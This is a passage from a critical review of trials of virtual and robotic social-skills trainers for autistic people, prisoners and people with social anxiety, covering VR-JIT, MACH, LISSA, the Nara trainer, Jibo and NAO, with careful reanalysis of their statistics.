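Trainees choose from a list of prepared answers, which they would not have in a real interview. As in the Hong Kong headset scenes, the list removes most of the demand on memory. A trainee may learn to spot the answer that sounds honest and hard-working, and still have nothing to say when a person asks about their last job. Reading the answer into the microphone only partly helps, because someone else wrote it. Prison classes rarely used the microphones because many men were practising in the same room. Some staff wanted the program to accept trainees' own answers, and many of the men found the prepared ones repetitive.

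The trials partly address this objection because they tested interview skills with a human interviewer and no list. In the version for autistic young people, a research assistant plays a friendly hiring manager and asks 15 set questions and up to ten others in about 15 minutes. Raters with experience of real interviews then score the video without knowing who had the training. This is staged role-play (level 2), but the trainee has to produce every answer.

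The two kinds of score were very different in the prison trial. Inside the program, the men averaged 90.8 out of 100 across all their interviews, so a typical interview ended with a job offer. In the mock interviews, raters scored nine skills from 1 to 5. The trained men's average rose from 3.07 to 3.24 per skill, while the comparison group's fell from 3.20 to 3.07. Smith reports a medium effect size of 0.60 (p < 0.001). But more than two fifths of that effect comes from the comparison group's decline, which may have happened because men who had received nothing new made less effort the second time.

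So trainees do learn something they can use without the list, though much less than their scores in the program suggest. They may mainly learn general rules. One man remembered that he should ask the interviewer questions and avoid one-word answers. Rules like these are easier to use in a real interview than a well-phrased answer about a fictional applicant's career.

The mock interviews also closely resemble the practice sessions. The rating scale for autistic trainees covers the skills the program teaches, plus overall rapport, and uses the same jobs. The interviewer is always friendly, so the test cannot show whether practice with a stern Molly helps with a stern person. Smith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between autistic students' mock-interview scores after training and later getting a competitive job, meaning one that pays at least the minimum wage and isn't reserved for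 disabled people. That correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in who got such a job.

### The first trial with autistic adults

*Virtual Reality Job Interview Training and 6-Month Vocational Outcomes for Young Adults* (Smith, 2016) describes a trial that randomly assigned 16 autistic young adults to VR-JIT and ten to their usual services. The trained group attended 90% of the sessions and improved more than the comparison group in mock interviews with professional actors (p < 0.05). Their confidence also rose more, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

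Six months later, 23 of the 26 answered a survey about work. The trained group had higher odds of having got a competitive position, with an odds ratio of 7.82 (p < 0.05). Odds are the number of people who got a position divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is the trained group's odds divided by the comparison group's. This does not make trained people nearly eight times as likely to get a position. If a quarter of the comparison group had got one, for example, a ratio of 7.82 would mean that about 72% of the trained group had, which is roughly three times the rate.

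The outcome included voluntary positions as well as paid ones, so it is broader than employment. Participants reported it themselves, and they knew which group they had been in.

Trained people who improved more in the mock interviews had also completed more job interviews by the six-month survey (r = 0.55). Interview skill alone is unlikely to explain the link, because applicants are invited to an interview before they can show it. Better skills may have given trainees the courage to apply for more jobs. Or the keenest job-seekers may have practised hardest and also sent the most applications, in which case the training need not have caused either.

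Fong, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions for improving employment outcomes for persons with autism spectrum disorders*, searched the research up to August 2017 for controlled studies of employment programmes that measured job outcomes. They found only three, including this small trial. The other two tested Project SEARCH, an internship programme in which autistic people train in a real workplace.

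### A version for autistic school leavers

Smith's team then adapted the program for autistic people aged 16 to 26. They showed VR-JIT to 24 autistic young people and 21 adults, including parents, teachers, employers and four employed autistic adults, and asked what to change. *Mixed methods implementation evaluation of virtual interview training for transition-age autistic youth* describes the adapted version, in which two hiring managers, Rita Muniz and Travis Bishop, replace Molly. The program selects one of their personalities at random. It also has 14 jobs to apply for and a new coach, Kendra.

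The reviewers also dropped negotiation from the list of skills and added talking about one's strengths, past experience and limitations. They had "sounding honest" renamed "being honest" and "sounding professional" renamed "being professional". The new names do not change how an interview works, but the old ones suggested that trainees were learning to pretend.

In *Virtual interview training for autistic transition age youth*, Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (2021) tested the new version with 71 students at five schools in Michigan and Ohio. Forty-eight used it alongside their school's normal preparation for work, and 23 had only the normal preparation. The students' own teachers ran the sessions over four to six weeks, so the trial is a better guide to ordinary use than a laboratory trial would be.

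Most students did what the researchers asked. *Virtual Interview Training for Autistic Transition-Age Youth* (Smith, Sherwood and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract on the trial, reports that they averaged 15 virtual interviews and about three and a half hours with the virtual managers. The trained students improved more than the comparison group in mock interviews, with a medium-to-large effect (p < 0.001 for the total score). Their interview anxiety also fell more, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They did not gain more confidence in their interviewing ability than the comparison group, which would be surprising if the training worked by making people more confident.

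The most striking result was for competitive employment, where the trained students' odds were 12.4 times those of the comparison group.

### Why a ratio of 12.4 needs replication

In a trial this small, a few people can change the odds ratio greatly. Suppose 26 of 48 trained students and two of 23 untrained ones had found jobs. These counts are invented, but they give a ratio of 12.4. One more hire among the untrained students would have lowered the ratio to 7.9, and one fewer would have raised it to 26. The 95% confidence interval for the invented counts runs from about 2.6 to 59, so the true effect could be moderate or implausibly large.

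Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With only two jobs in the comparison group, a ratio below about 5 would not have been statistically significant. If the training really doubled the odds of employment, a trial like this could produce a significant result only when chance made the effect look more than twice as large as it was. Researchers and readers pay more attention to significant results, so the estimates that become known are too high on average.

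The job follow-up probably did not cover everyone either. In this trial, mock-interview scores had a correlation of 0.31 with later jobs (p = 0.03), which implies that at most about 50 of the 71 students had both a score and a known job outcome. Students who had found work may have been easier to reach or more willing to reply.

Other trials with autistic people add little evidence on transfer. A second school trial used the original program with about 14 students. Kessler Foundation's *Pilot study of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training (VR-JIT) for autistic adolescents* (2022) presents it as evidence that schools could fit the training into their curriculum, but the researchers did not track the students' later employment. Tan, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, reviewed 38 studies with autistic people and other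 groups. They found mostly promising results but warned that several samples were small and called for larger trials that measure real-life outcomes.

A replication by people with no connection to the program would be especially useful. SIMmersion sells the program, Smith helped develop it, and the company's general manager and chief script engineer were co-authors of the school trial.

In *A type 1 hybrid multi-site randomized controlled trial protocol*, Smith, Merle and colleagues describe their plan for a larger trial at 16 schools. Power lists what appears to be the same trial, which compares the training with usual support for autistic high-school students who are out of work or looking for a job. No results seem to have been published yet.

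### The same program in two prisons

Smith's team ran the best available check on the employment results with a different population, 101 men close to release from two Michigan prisons. All lived in "Vocational Villages", where prisoners learn trades such as welding and carpentry. Sixty-six used VR-JIT in addition to the Villages' usual training, and the other 35 had only the usual training. The team had planned for 150 men, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment.

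The trial did not select men for autism, so it is only indirect evidence about autistic applicants. But its measure of employment was unusually good, because the researchers compared what the men told them with payslips that parole agents had recorded in a database.

Within six months of release, 82.3% of the trained men and 73.5% of the others had found a competitive job. The percentages match 51 of 62 men and 25 of 34, since the researchers had no job outcomes for five of the 101. From these counts, the unadjusted odds ratio is:

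(51 ÷ 11) ÷ (25 ÷ 9) = 4.64 ÷ 2.78 ≈ 1.7

The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 4.5, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a modest harm. Smith reports a p-value of 0.15 for the difference, but this is a one-tailed value, which counts only chance results that favour the training. The more usual two-tailed value would be about 0.3.

Smith then adjusted for ten other characteristics of the men and their circumstances. The odds ratio rose to 3.76, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.032. Smith justifies the one-tailed test by pointing to the benefits found in earlier trials. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of 0.064 and a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 15.

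### How 1.7 became 3.76

Part of the increase probably comes from differences between the groups. The trained men had more arrests on average than the others (7.0 against 5.0), fewer of them had studied beyond high school (41% against 51%), and they did slightly worse in the first mock interview. In the model, a longer record of imprisonment, less education and weaker interview skills count as handicaps, so adjusting for them raises the estimated effect of the training. However, fewer of the trained men had a disability or psychiatric diagnosis (29% against 43%), a difference in the other direction.

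Adjusted odds ratios are also larger for a mathematical reason, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. Suppose half of all applicants have poor prospects and half have good ones, and training multiplies everyone's odds by exactly 4.

| Applicants | Hired without training | Hired with training | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects | 20% | 50% | 4 |
| Good prospects | 80% | 94% | 4 |
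| Everyone together | 50% | 72% | 2.6 |

The ratios of 4 and 2.6 are both correct, but 4 compares applicants with similar prospects and 2.6 compares whole groups. A ratio from a model that accounts for prospects therefore can't be compared directly with one calculated from raw counts, and it will usually look more impressive.

The third problem is more serious: the model estimates 11 effects, including that of the training, from data in which only 20 men failed to find a job. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten such men per estimate, which would be 110. With fewer than two, estimates tend to be too large and can change a lot when the researcher adds or removes a variable. For instance, the estimated odds ratio for having a job offer before release was 8, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 42.

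The model also leaves out the men's trades, which differed widely between the groups. In the comparison group, 31% had trained in automotive technology, compared with 11% of the men who used VR-JIT, and carpentry was more common among the VR-JIT users. Local demand for mechanics and carpenters could easily affect employment as much as a few hours of interview practice.

Some of the report's figures conflict. Its discussion section gives employment rates of 80.6% and 67.6% and an adjusted odds ratio of 3.23. Those rates fit 50 of 62 and 23 of 34 men, which differs from the main results by three jobs. The report also gives two figures for how much sooner the trained men found work, 14 days and about 23 days. All of these figures favour the trained men, but a difference of three jobs matters in a trial with 20 unemployed men.

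Smith calls the results "compelling evidence" of an added benefit, which is fair for mock-interview skills but too strong for employment. On the simplest reading of the main figures, nine more men in every hundred found work, and this could be chance. An earlier pilot with 44 men at the same prisons had a similar result, with 82% employed compared with 69%. Together, the two trials make a modest benefit more likely than none.

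These results make a benefit as large as the one in the school trial less believable. That trial's odds ratio of 12.4 would have raised employment here from 73.5% to about 97%. But the Villages were very good at getting men into work, which left little room for improvement, and autistic school leavers may gain more from interview practice than trained welders do.

The effect on fear of interviews was also uncertain. Anxiety scores fell from 88.6 to 82.0 in the trained group and from 84.1 to 81.5 in the comparison group. The trained men improved more (one-tailed p = 0.050), but they started more anxious, and the two groups' final scores were almost the same.

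### Relationships after the job offer

Getting a job is a level 5 outcome, but it depends on a short meeting with a stranger. The trials measured staged role-play and then employment, without observing any everyday conversation in between. They recorded whether a person got a job within six months, which shows little about how long the person stayed or whether colleagues were glad to have them.

For autistic people, keeping a job may be harder than the interview. Fong and colleagues cite several studies in which autistic workers were more likely to lose jobs over behaviour and social interaction than over the work itself. CenterWatch's *Work Chat*, a copy of a trial registry entry, states that nearly 90% of dismissals are attributed to social difficulties. These explanations presumably come largely from employers, and dismissed workers might describe the same events differently. Fong and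 colleagues also cite research linking colleagues' understanding and workplace adjustments to better outcomes, so part of the solution depends on other people in the workplace.

Interview training might still improve relationships indirectly. Someone who gets a job will see the same people every day, which gives them far more social practice than any program could and may lead to a friendship. Interviews also suit software practice well because users have an obvious reason to move on to real ones. The six-month surveys could have included questions about friends at work, but the reported outcomes cover only interviews, positions and time spent searching.

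SIMmersion and Smith's team have since built WorkChat, which simulates a working day. Users first take lessons in skills such as reading social cues and staying calm when a supervisor criticises them. They then practise conversations with a virtual customer, colleague and supervisor. In the last stage, these conversations take place over a single day in a three-dimensional workplace, where handling a customer badly in the morning may lead to a talk with the supervisor later. Interview trainers that score voice, gaze or facial expression are designed to make users more convincing in the interview, whereas WorkChat lets them practise for the job after they are hired.

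*Enhancing pre-employment transition services* (Smith, Sherwood and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned randomised trial that is also better suited to the question. It measures whether autistic young people are still in work nine months later, and the comparison group does a different activity to control for attention. The researchers planned to check whether any gain in employment came through better social ability at work.

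The trial seems to have been much smaller than planned. The CenterWatch entry, last updated in December 2025, lists 300 participants. Tundra Space's *Social Cognitive Skills Training for Work*, a copy updated in May 2026, lists 44 participants and a completion date in January 2026. If those 44 were split evenly, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 30% of one group in work against 70% of the other, but would probably miss anything much smaller. Veeva's *An online evaluation of work chat* lists a second trial with 234 participants, in which the comparison group gets the program only after the researchers have collected their data. Neither trial appears to have published results.

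## Trainers that respond to voice, gaze and facial expression, on screen and as robots

The interview program VR-JIT scores trainees on which answers they pick, so mumbling or looking at the floor doesn't affect the score. A human interviewer would notice both, and a human trainer would comment on them. Several research groups have therefore built agents that record the user with a camera and microphone and give advice on delivery.

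The main screen-based systems are MACH (My Automated Conversation coacH) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, LISSA (Live Interactive Social Skills Assistance) from the University of Rochester, and an automated trainer from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan. Computer scientist Ehsan Hoque worked on both MACH and LISSA.

### From a recording to advice

The software first reduces the recording to numbers. *MACH* (Hoque, Courgeon and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that gave every video frame a smile score from 0 to 100 and tracked the point between the user's eyes to detect nods and head shakes. It counted a silence of at least half a second as a pause. It also measured loudness, changes in pitch, syllables per minute and the share of words that were fillers, such as "umm" and "basically". MACH transcribed the words but did not analyse their meaning, so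 a student who gave an irrelevant answer in a lively voice would still have done well.

The measurements were imperfect. In a test on 178 photographs of facial expressions, MACH's smile detector found all 29 happy faces. Its reported precision of 0.69 implies that it also picked out about 13 faces that were not happy.

In Hoque and colleagues' trainer, students were interviewed by an animated careers counsellor and then saw a graph of their smiles throughout the interview, with figures for pauses, speaking rate, fillers and variation in pitch. They could compare these across attempts and replay the video above a transcript in which loud words had taller bars, slow words took up more space and gaps showed the pauses. Hoque and colleagues left students to decide what counted as a good score, because they considered good interview performance largely subjective.

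*A Virtual Conversational Agent for Teens with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Ali, Razavi and colleagues, 2018) describes LISSA, a trainer in which an animated woman chats with the user about films or free time. Four icons below her represent eye contact, smiling, volume and body movement. Each is green but flashes red when the user should adjust that behaviour. A summary afterwards shows how many reminders the user got, how long the icons stayed green and how quickly the user reacted.

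To decide when an icon should flash, the researchers collected 46 videos of 23 non-autistic young adults talking to LISSA. Six psychology students marked the moments when the speaker needed a reminder. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers kept only the moments that at least three students had marked, and trained a statistical model to recognise similar moments from the face and voice. A red icon is therefore a prediction that several psychology students would have corrected a non-autistic young adult at that point. Ali and colleagues concede that this may seem a poor basis for advice to autistic teenagers. They chose non-autistic participants because they worried that operators without training as therapists would give autistic participants a bad impression.

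The Nara trainer compares the user with people who are good at the task. *Embodied conversational agents for multimodal automated social skills training* (Tanaka, Negoro and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the user watches a recording of a skilled speaker, then spends a minute telling an animated character about something fun they did recently. The program measures features such as speaking rate, loudness, pitch and the share of video frames in which the user smiles. A radar chart compares the user's results on each feature with those of the model speakers, and the user is told to copy the models in every respect.

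The program then praises the feature on which the user is closest to the models. It criticises the feature at the median distance (the third closest of five, for example) rather than the furthest, because a professional trainer had advised the team that people with social difficulties might be unable to improve their weakest point at all. This is sensible teaching, and a program built only to raise scores would probably not do this.

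The Nara trainer also predicts an overall score out of 100 from four measurements: words per minute, loudness, the use of long words and smiling. The predictions correlated with human ratings of the stories at 0.55, so they explained about 30% of the variation in those ratings.

### MACH and the value of feedback

Hoque and colleagues tested MACH with 90 third-year students at MIT, 53 women and 37 men, who were likely to be looking for internships. Each had a mock interview with a human careers counsellor. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three treatments: half an hour of videos with interview tips, practice with MACH followed by watching themselves on video, or the same practice with MACH's measurements added. A week after the first interview, the same counsellor interviewed them again, with different questions.

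Two other counsellors rated the recordings from 1 to 7 without knowing which treatment a student had received or whether the interview was the first or the second. The judging was better than in most of the trials of human-led training.

The students who saw MACH's measurements improved more than those who watched the tips (p = 0.008) and those who practised without measurements (p = 0.010). Tanaka and colleagues put the gain at about one point on the seven-point scale. Practising with the agent and watching the recording was not enough to raise the ratings, which suggests that the feedback mattered more than the rehearsal. However, students could practise up to three times, and those with feedback may have chosen to practise more.

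The gain appeared only among the women, as the men's ratings were similar across the three treatments. With about 12 men per treatment, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit for them. It also paired women with a female interviewer and men with a male one, so the difference between women and men might come from the interviewers.

MACH's results are level 2, a staged role-play with a person. The second interview took place within days of the practice, and there was no later test. The participants were students at a highly selective university, not chosen for autism or social anxiety. Seeing the graph may be enough for a student who has never noticed that they stop smiling after the greeting, but someone who is terrified of the interviewer probably needs more.

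### LISSA and the autistic teenagers

Ali and colleagues tried LISSA with nine autistic teenagers aged 13 to 17, eight of them boys, who were already receiving behavioural therapy. Each had one session, with a five-minute conversation and a four-minute one. The study had no control group and did not test the teenagers with a human partner. Its results consist of opinions, so they do not reach even the first outcome level.

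Most of the teenagers found the feedback useful, said it matched what people had told them in earlier face-to-face training, and felt that LISSA understood them. But one complained that LISSA had missed a small smile and added, "if I go too big then people are gonna think I am creepy." Another said that they made good eye contact with people and found it awkward only with LISSA. Both thought that LISSA's feedback called for behaviour different from what works with people.

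They may have been right. LISSA's feedback and conversation ran as separate modules, so the smile icon did not depend on what the user was talking about. A smile that suits a story about a holiday might be quite wrong after "I had an awful day".

The teenagers also noticed the flashing red far more than the return to green, so corrections were clearer to them than successes. Ali and colleagues proposed having the agent say things like "You have good eye contact now". *Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (2019) describes a version for older people that had already dropped the icons and charts because they might be too demanding. It gave advice in speech and text instead, and ended with a summary of strong and weak areas.

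Ali and colleagues describe LISSA as exploratory and not yet ready for a randomised trial. One of the teenagers said they might play with it but would not use it as actual training.

### The Nara trainer with autistic children and young people

Tanaka and colleagues tested the 2017 version with ten autistic boys and young men aged 7 to 19. Each told a story to a stranger, used the trainer for 50 minutes and told the story to the same stranger again. A clinical psychologist with experience of social skills training watched the recordings in random order and rated the storytelling from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 3.9 before training to 5.5 after.

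The study had no control group, which is a serious problem because almost anybody tells a story better the second time, particularly to a listener they have met before. The three youngest children, aged 7 to 9, gained an average of three points, and the other seven gained an average of one. The youngest had also started lowest, so they had the most room to improve.

The ratings of individual skills support the same conclusion. Story structure and eye contact also improved, although the trainer had given no feedback on either. The participants may have become more relaxed, which improved everything, or the psychologist may have formed a general impression of each recording that affected every rating. The second explanation is quite likely, because all 12 of the separate skills had correlations of at least 0.73 with the overall score.

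The researchers invited everyone back after three months, and three came. Their overall scores before training, after training and at follow-up were:

| Participant | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Aged 11 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Aged 12 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Tanaka and colleagues say that two of the three kept their skills, but acknowledge that this might just reflect repetition of the task. The 12-year-old had not improved during training, so only the 9-year-old's scores show a lasting gain.

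### Four weeks with the Nara trainer

Later versions covered more of what human trainers do. *Analyzing Self-Efficacy and Summary Feedback in Automated Social Skills Training* (2021) describes a version in which users watched five videos of a skill done well and three of it done badly. Three psychiatrists wrote the scenarios.

*The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training* (Tanaka, Saga and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version, which has an animated character called Rei and teaches four skills: listening, making requests, declining requests and expressing positive feelings. Rei picks each reply by looking for keywords in what the user says. If there are none, a language model finds the prepared keyword closest in meaning. The program then predicts how psychiatrists would have rated the user on seven criteria, including eye contact and facial expression. These predictions were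 not very accurate, and their best correlation with real psychiatrists' ratings was 0.53.

The study recruited 26 healthy Japanese adults aged 20 to 35, of whom 18 finished. Nine practised in the laboratory once a week for four weeks, for up to half an hour each time, while the other nine had no training. Participants chose their group according to how many visits they could manage, so the trial was not randomised.

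Before and after the four weeks, all participants did three role-plays with a psychiatrist. They had to show empathy, talk about themselves and solve a problem with their "mother". The training had not included these tasks, so the study tested transfer to new material as well as to a human partner. Raters scored the videos from 0 to 5 without knowing the participant's group or the recording date.

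| Rating by blind judges | Trained, before → after | Untrained, before → after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.17 → 4.48 | 4.46 → 4.46 | 0.03 |
| Body direction and distance | 4.44 → 4.52 | 4.61 → 4.56 | 0.10 |
| Eye contact | 4.35 → 4.37 | 4.52 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Fluency | 4.11 → 4.37 | 4.39 → 4.54 | 0.30 |
| Facial expression | 3.96 → 4.04 | 4.02 → 4.07 | 0.46 |
| Vocal variation | 4.26 → 4.37 | 4.48 → 4.57 | 0.61 |

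Only clarity, meaning how clearly and logically a person tries to express something, improved significantly more in the trained group. Rei's feedback included remarks such as "You should provide more concrete reasons for declining," so the gain was in what people said. Four weeks of feedback on eye contact and facial expression had no detectable effect on either, though most people started above 4 out of 5 and had little room to improve.

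Even the gain in clarity is doubtful. The trained group started lower and only caught up. There were seven ratings, and seven independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 30% of the time even if the training did nothing. The analysis also pooled the three role-plays and appears, from the reported statistics, to have treated them as 54 independent performances rather than three each by 18 people. Role-plays by the same person are not independent, so the true p-value is probably higher than 0.03.

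The seventh rating, social appropriateness, is arguably the most important. Its published averages match those for fluency to the second decimal place in both groups, before and after. This looks like a copying error, so the result for social appropriateness is unclear.

The trained participants also reported more general confidence in their abilities (p = 0.02) and less anxiety at the time of testing (p = 0.04). About half of each difference came from the untrained group getting worse. Average scores on the Liebowitz scale, a standard social anxiety questionnaire, went up slightly in both groups. Tanaka and colleagues did not test anyone again later.

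The team has since moved the training to the web. *Web-Based Multimodal Learning System to Develop Social Communication Skills* (2025) reports a four-week study with 60 people from the general population, who became more confident about declining requests, among other improvements. The study relied on questionnaires, so it provides weaker evidence about behaviour than the smaller study before it. The system still selects its responses rather than generating them, and the Nara group does not seem to have published a trainer that uses a large language model to hold the conversation.

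### A small-talk robot in 25 homes

In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025), a Yale University study, 25 autistic adults aged 18 to 68 had a small tabletop robot called Jibo at home for about a week. Ten of the adults lived with caregivers, and four had an intellectual disability. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, supplied the robot's side of the conversation.

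The researchers first asked 50 autistic adults which conversational skills they wanted to improve. The most common answers were keeping up a balanced exchange (78%), managing anxiety (70%) and starting conversations (54%). The robot's training covered starting a conversation, finding a general topic, keeping the exchange going, and changing the subject or ending the conversation. This is much more of an ordinary conversation than Noora covers with its single replies.

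Jibo looked up at irregular times during a period the user had chosen, unless its sensors detected other people. In early sessions it told the user to make eye contact and say hello. It gradually dropped these prompts until the user had to notice it looking up and speak first. Fading the prompts directly addresses the demand on memory that limits many other programs.

After eight to twelve turns of conversation, a light on Jibo turned blue and the robot's voice became more formal. Jibo then gave the user some praise and suggested one improvement, such as saying more about their own hobbies. If a user kept breaking one of the rules of small talk, Jibo acted out a better conversation by turning from side to side and playing both parts.

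GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for the robot Jibo, and a second copy of the model checked each one before Jibo spoke it. The second copy rejected 65% of the first drafts, mostly for being too long.

Users started 34% of the conversations in their first session and 64% in their last. They looked at the robot in 24% of their turns at first and in 51% at the end. All 25 users improved on both measures. But Jibo also waited longer and longer for the user to speak first, which may explain some of the rise in conversations started by users. Losing the hints would have had the opposite effect, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

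These are level 1 results because the robot was the only partner. People may have looked at the robot more often after a week because they had become comfortable with a new gadget. Ramnauth and colleagues make this point themselves, and they avoid strong claims because they had no control group. They also did not follow users up.

The evidence about interactions with other people comes from interviews. Eighteen of the adults and ten caregivers mentioned improvements that the robot's measurements had not captured. One participant reported using Jibo's advice about follow-up questions when talking to colleagues, and a parent said her daughter now joined in at dinner and asked others about their day. The training aims for this kind of transfer, which is level 4 by report. But everyone interviewed knew about the training and had just spent a week with an appealing robot, which may have made their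 accounts more favourable.

One participant said they enjoyed the chats when there was no one else to talk to. A week is too short to tell whether such a person then seeks out more people or fewer.

The Yale laboratory used a stronger test in an earlier home study (Scassellati and colleagues, 2018). Twelve autistic children practised with a robot and a caregiver for half an hour every day for a month. When tested afterwards with an adult and no robot, the children had become better at joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person), so comfort with the robot cannot explain the result. But this study had no control group either, so practice at the test might account for part of the gain.

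### NAO and the robots that assist a therapist

Therapists and researchers have mostly used robots with children, usually to supplement treatment by a person. The most useful trial for judging what a robot adds compared Pivotal Response Treatment with and without one. In this treatment, a therapist builds on what the child already wants to do and uses natural rewards, such as handing over a toy the child has asked for. The robot was NAO, a plastic humanoid a little under 60 centimetres tall.

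*Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Puglisi, Caprì and colleagues, 2022) summarises this trial by van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues. The trial randomly assigned 73 autistic children to the treatment alone (25), the treatment with NAO (25) or standard care (23). The children treated with NAO improved more in social communication than either other group. The summary doesn't report how large the difference was, who judged it or whether it lasted, so the outcome level is unclear.

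The comparison is still good, because both treatment groups had a therapist and the same method. A difference between them is evidence about the robot, or about the extra interest and enthusiasm that comes with it. That interest may be what helps a child who would otherwise ignore the therapist.

NAO can't make facial expressions, so it is a strange choice for teaching children to read or produce them. According to Puglisi and colleagues, researchers most often have a hidden adult control NAO and similar robots remotely. This arrangement saves less work than it appears to, and the child is practising with a person who speaks through the robot.

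Other recent trials are inconclusive. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025) reviews eight robot studies with autistic children. The average study had 36 participants and nine sessions of about 25 minutes. In a Greek trial with 51 children, social skills improved both with the NAO robot and with human therapists alone, although the NAO group did better on some measures. The pandemic prevented a follow-up. In a study of only five children, joint attention improved while the children paid less and less attention to NAO, which suggests that the novelty wears off.

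The review also covers a study that compared therapy with a live dog to therapy with a robot dog in 65 children with autism or Down syndrome. Children in the live dog group gained more in emotional attunement and regulation, but the groups differed little in other social skills. Few trials compare a robot with something else that children find exciting, though these are more informative than trials that compare it with ordinary lessons.

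### A better conversation or a better score

The best evidence that feedback on the face helps comes from a small experiment in the 2017 Nara paper. Eighteen graduate students used the trainer for 50 minutes. Half got feedback on voice and language only, and the other half also got feedback on smiling and head position. Before and after training, they told a story to somebody they knew, and an experienced human trainer rated the recordings in random order. Ratings for the group with the extra feedback rose by 1.1 points out of 7, significantly more than for the other group (one-tailed p = 0.03, or about 0.05 by the usual two-tailed test). The group with the extra feedback also smiled slightly more after training, while the other group smiled slightly less.

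So smiling more may well make a speaker look better, at least to this judge. But the students were telling a story about something fun, which suits a smile. The judge was also a social skills trainer, and trainers teach people to smile and face the listener. His ratings show that the students moved towards what trainers recommend, but not whether the listener enjoyed the story more.

A trainer's score sometimes clearly fails to reflect how well the conversation is going. Jibo's rules for small talk penalised long or specific answers. Many users gave longer and more specific answers as the week went on, so by the robot's standard they were getting worse. Ramnauth and colleagues are surely right to read this as a sign that users were becoming more comfortable and wanted to talk about something more substantial.

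One man told Jibo that he had fed his cat, Cheddar, and Jibo started asking about cheese. The researchers attribute such misunderstandings to autistic people's tendency to mention names without considering what the listener knows. But a human listener would probably have worked out that Cheddar was the cat, or asked, so a trainer that treats the misunderstanding as the user's mistake is teaching people to talk to robots.

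Monitoring one's own face can also be a burden. One autistic adult in the Yale survey described "a debilitating consciousness about my eye contact and posture" and never knew afterwards whether they had done the right thing. An icon that flashes red whenever they look away could make conversation harder for somebody like that. A separate objection is that autistic people shouldn't have to perform eye contact at all. Advice on what to say, such as asking a follow-up question, at least directs attention to the other person.

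In a job interview, the score may be all that matters. Hoque and colleagues cite a report that the hotel chain Holiday Inn rejected applicants who smiled less than a set amount. Those applicants had good reason to practise smiling, even if it did not improve the conversation. Friends do not apply a threshold, and their reactions are harder to predict from a count of smiles.

The conversation partners are the obvious people to ask. The counsellors who interviewed the MIT students rated them after each interview, but the paper reports only the ratings of the two counsellors who watched the recordings.

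## Facing virtual people in treatment for social anxiety

The trainers described so far teach people what to say or how to say it. Therapists who use virtual people to treat social anxiety disorder, the form severe enough for a diagnosis, mostly want patients to learn instead that talking is bearable and that nothing terrible follows. The patient might talk to a virtual shop assistant or a virtual date.

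Several randomised trials have compared exposure to virtual people with exposure in vivo (in real life). Facing real people worked much better in one trial, while facing virtual people worked better in another.

### Why exposure works

Therapists long explained exposure as fear wearing off with repetition. *Maximizing exposure therapy* (2014), by the psychologist Michelle Craske and colleagues, sets out another explanation, the inhibitory learning account. According to Wechsler, Kümpers and Mühlberger, in *Inferiority or Even Superiority of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy in Phobias?* (2019), this account gives less weight to how far fear drops during a session than to whether the patient forms a competing expectation that the feared situation is harmless and can recall it at other times and in other places.

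Suppose a man expects his colleagues to laugh at him if he speaks at lunch. He speaks, and they answer him and go on eating. He now has a second expectation, that they will answer him, but he still has the first, and the two compete the next time he sits down with them.

This would explain why fear so often comes back after successful treatment. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, a meeting report, describes fear returning with time or with a change of setting. The return of fear after a change of setting is called renewal. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the classic experiment, in which rats learn to fear a signal in one chamber and unlearn the fear in another with a different floor, walls and smell. When the researchers put them back in the first chamber, the signal frightens them again.

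Before an exercise, therapists who accept the account ask patients to say exactly what they expect to go wrong. Afterwards, patients compare this with what happened, and they should learn more the more the outcome surprises them. The therapists also vary the settings so that the new expectation isn't tied to one place.

The evidence that exposure works is much stronger than the evidence that it works in this way. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023), in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, write that causal evidence for the model's assumptions "remains elusive". Anything derived from the model is therefore a prediction to check against the trials.

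### What the account predicts for an agent

A virtual colleague cannot think badly of anyone. A patient who keeps this in mind may get through lunch with virtual colleagues calmly but learn nothing about whether lunch with real ones is safe.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard formula for learning from surprise, shows how much this could matter. It gives each cue in a situation a strength, which here means how strongly the cue makes the person expect humiliation. In the simplest version, every cue present changes by the same amount after each experience:

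change = learning rate × (what happened − sum of the strengths of all cues present)

Suppose talking to strangers has a strength of 0.8 and wearing a headset has a strength of 0. The patient talks to virtual strangers and no humiliation follows, so "what happened" is 0. Both strengths fall until they add up to 0, with talking at 0.4 and the headset at −0.4. The patient now feels no fear in the headset, but half of the original fear remains when the headset comes off.

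A patient who was sure from the start that software can't judge anyone does worse. If the headset starts at −0.6, the patient expects little harm and is barely surprised when none comes, so the fear of talking falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. More virtual scenes would not help, because the headset is present in all of them and already cancels the fear. The patient also attributes some of the safety of a real conversation to the café where it happens, but can then practise somewhere else. A second real setting would lower the fear of talking from 0.4 to 0.2, and a third would lower it to 0.1.

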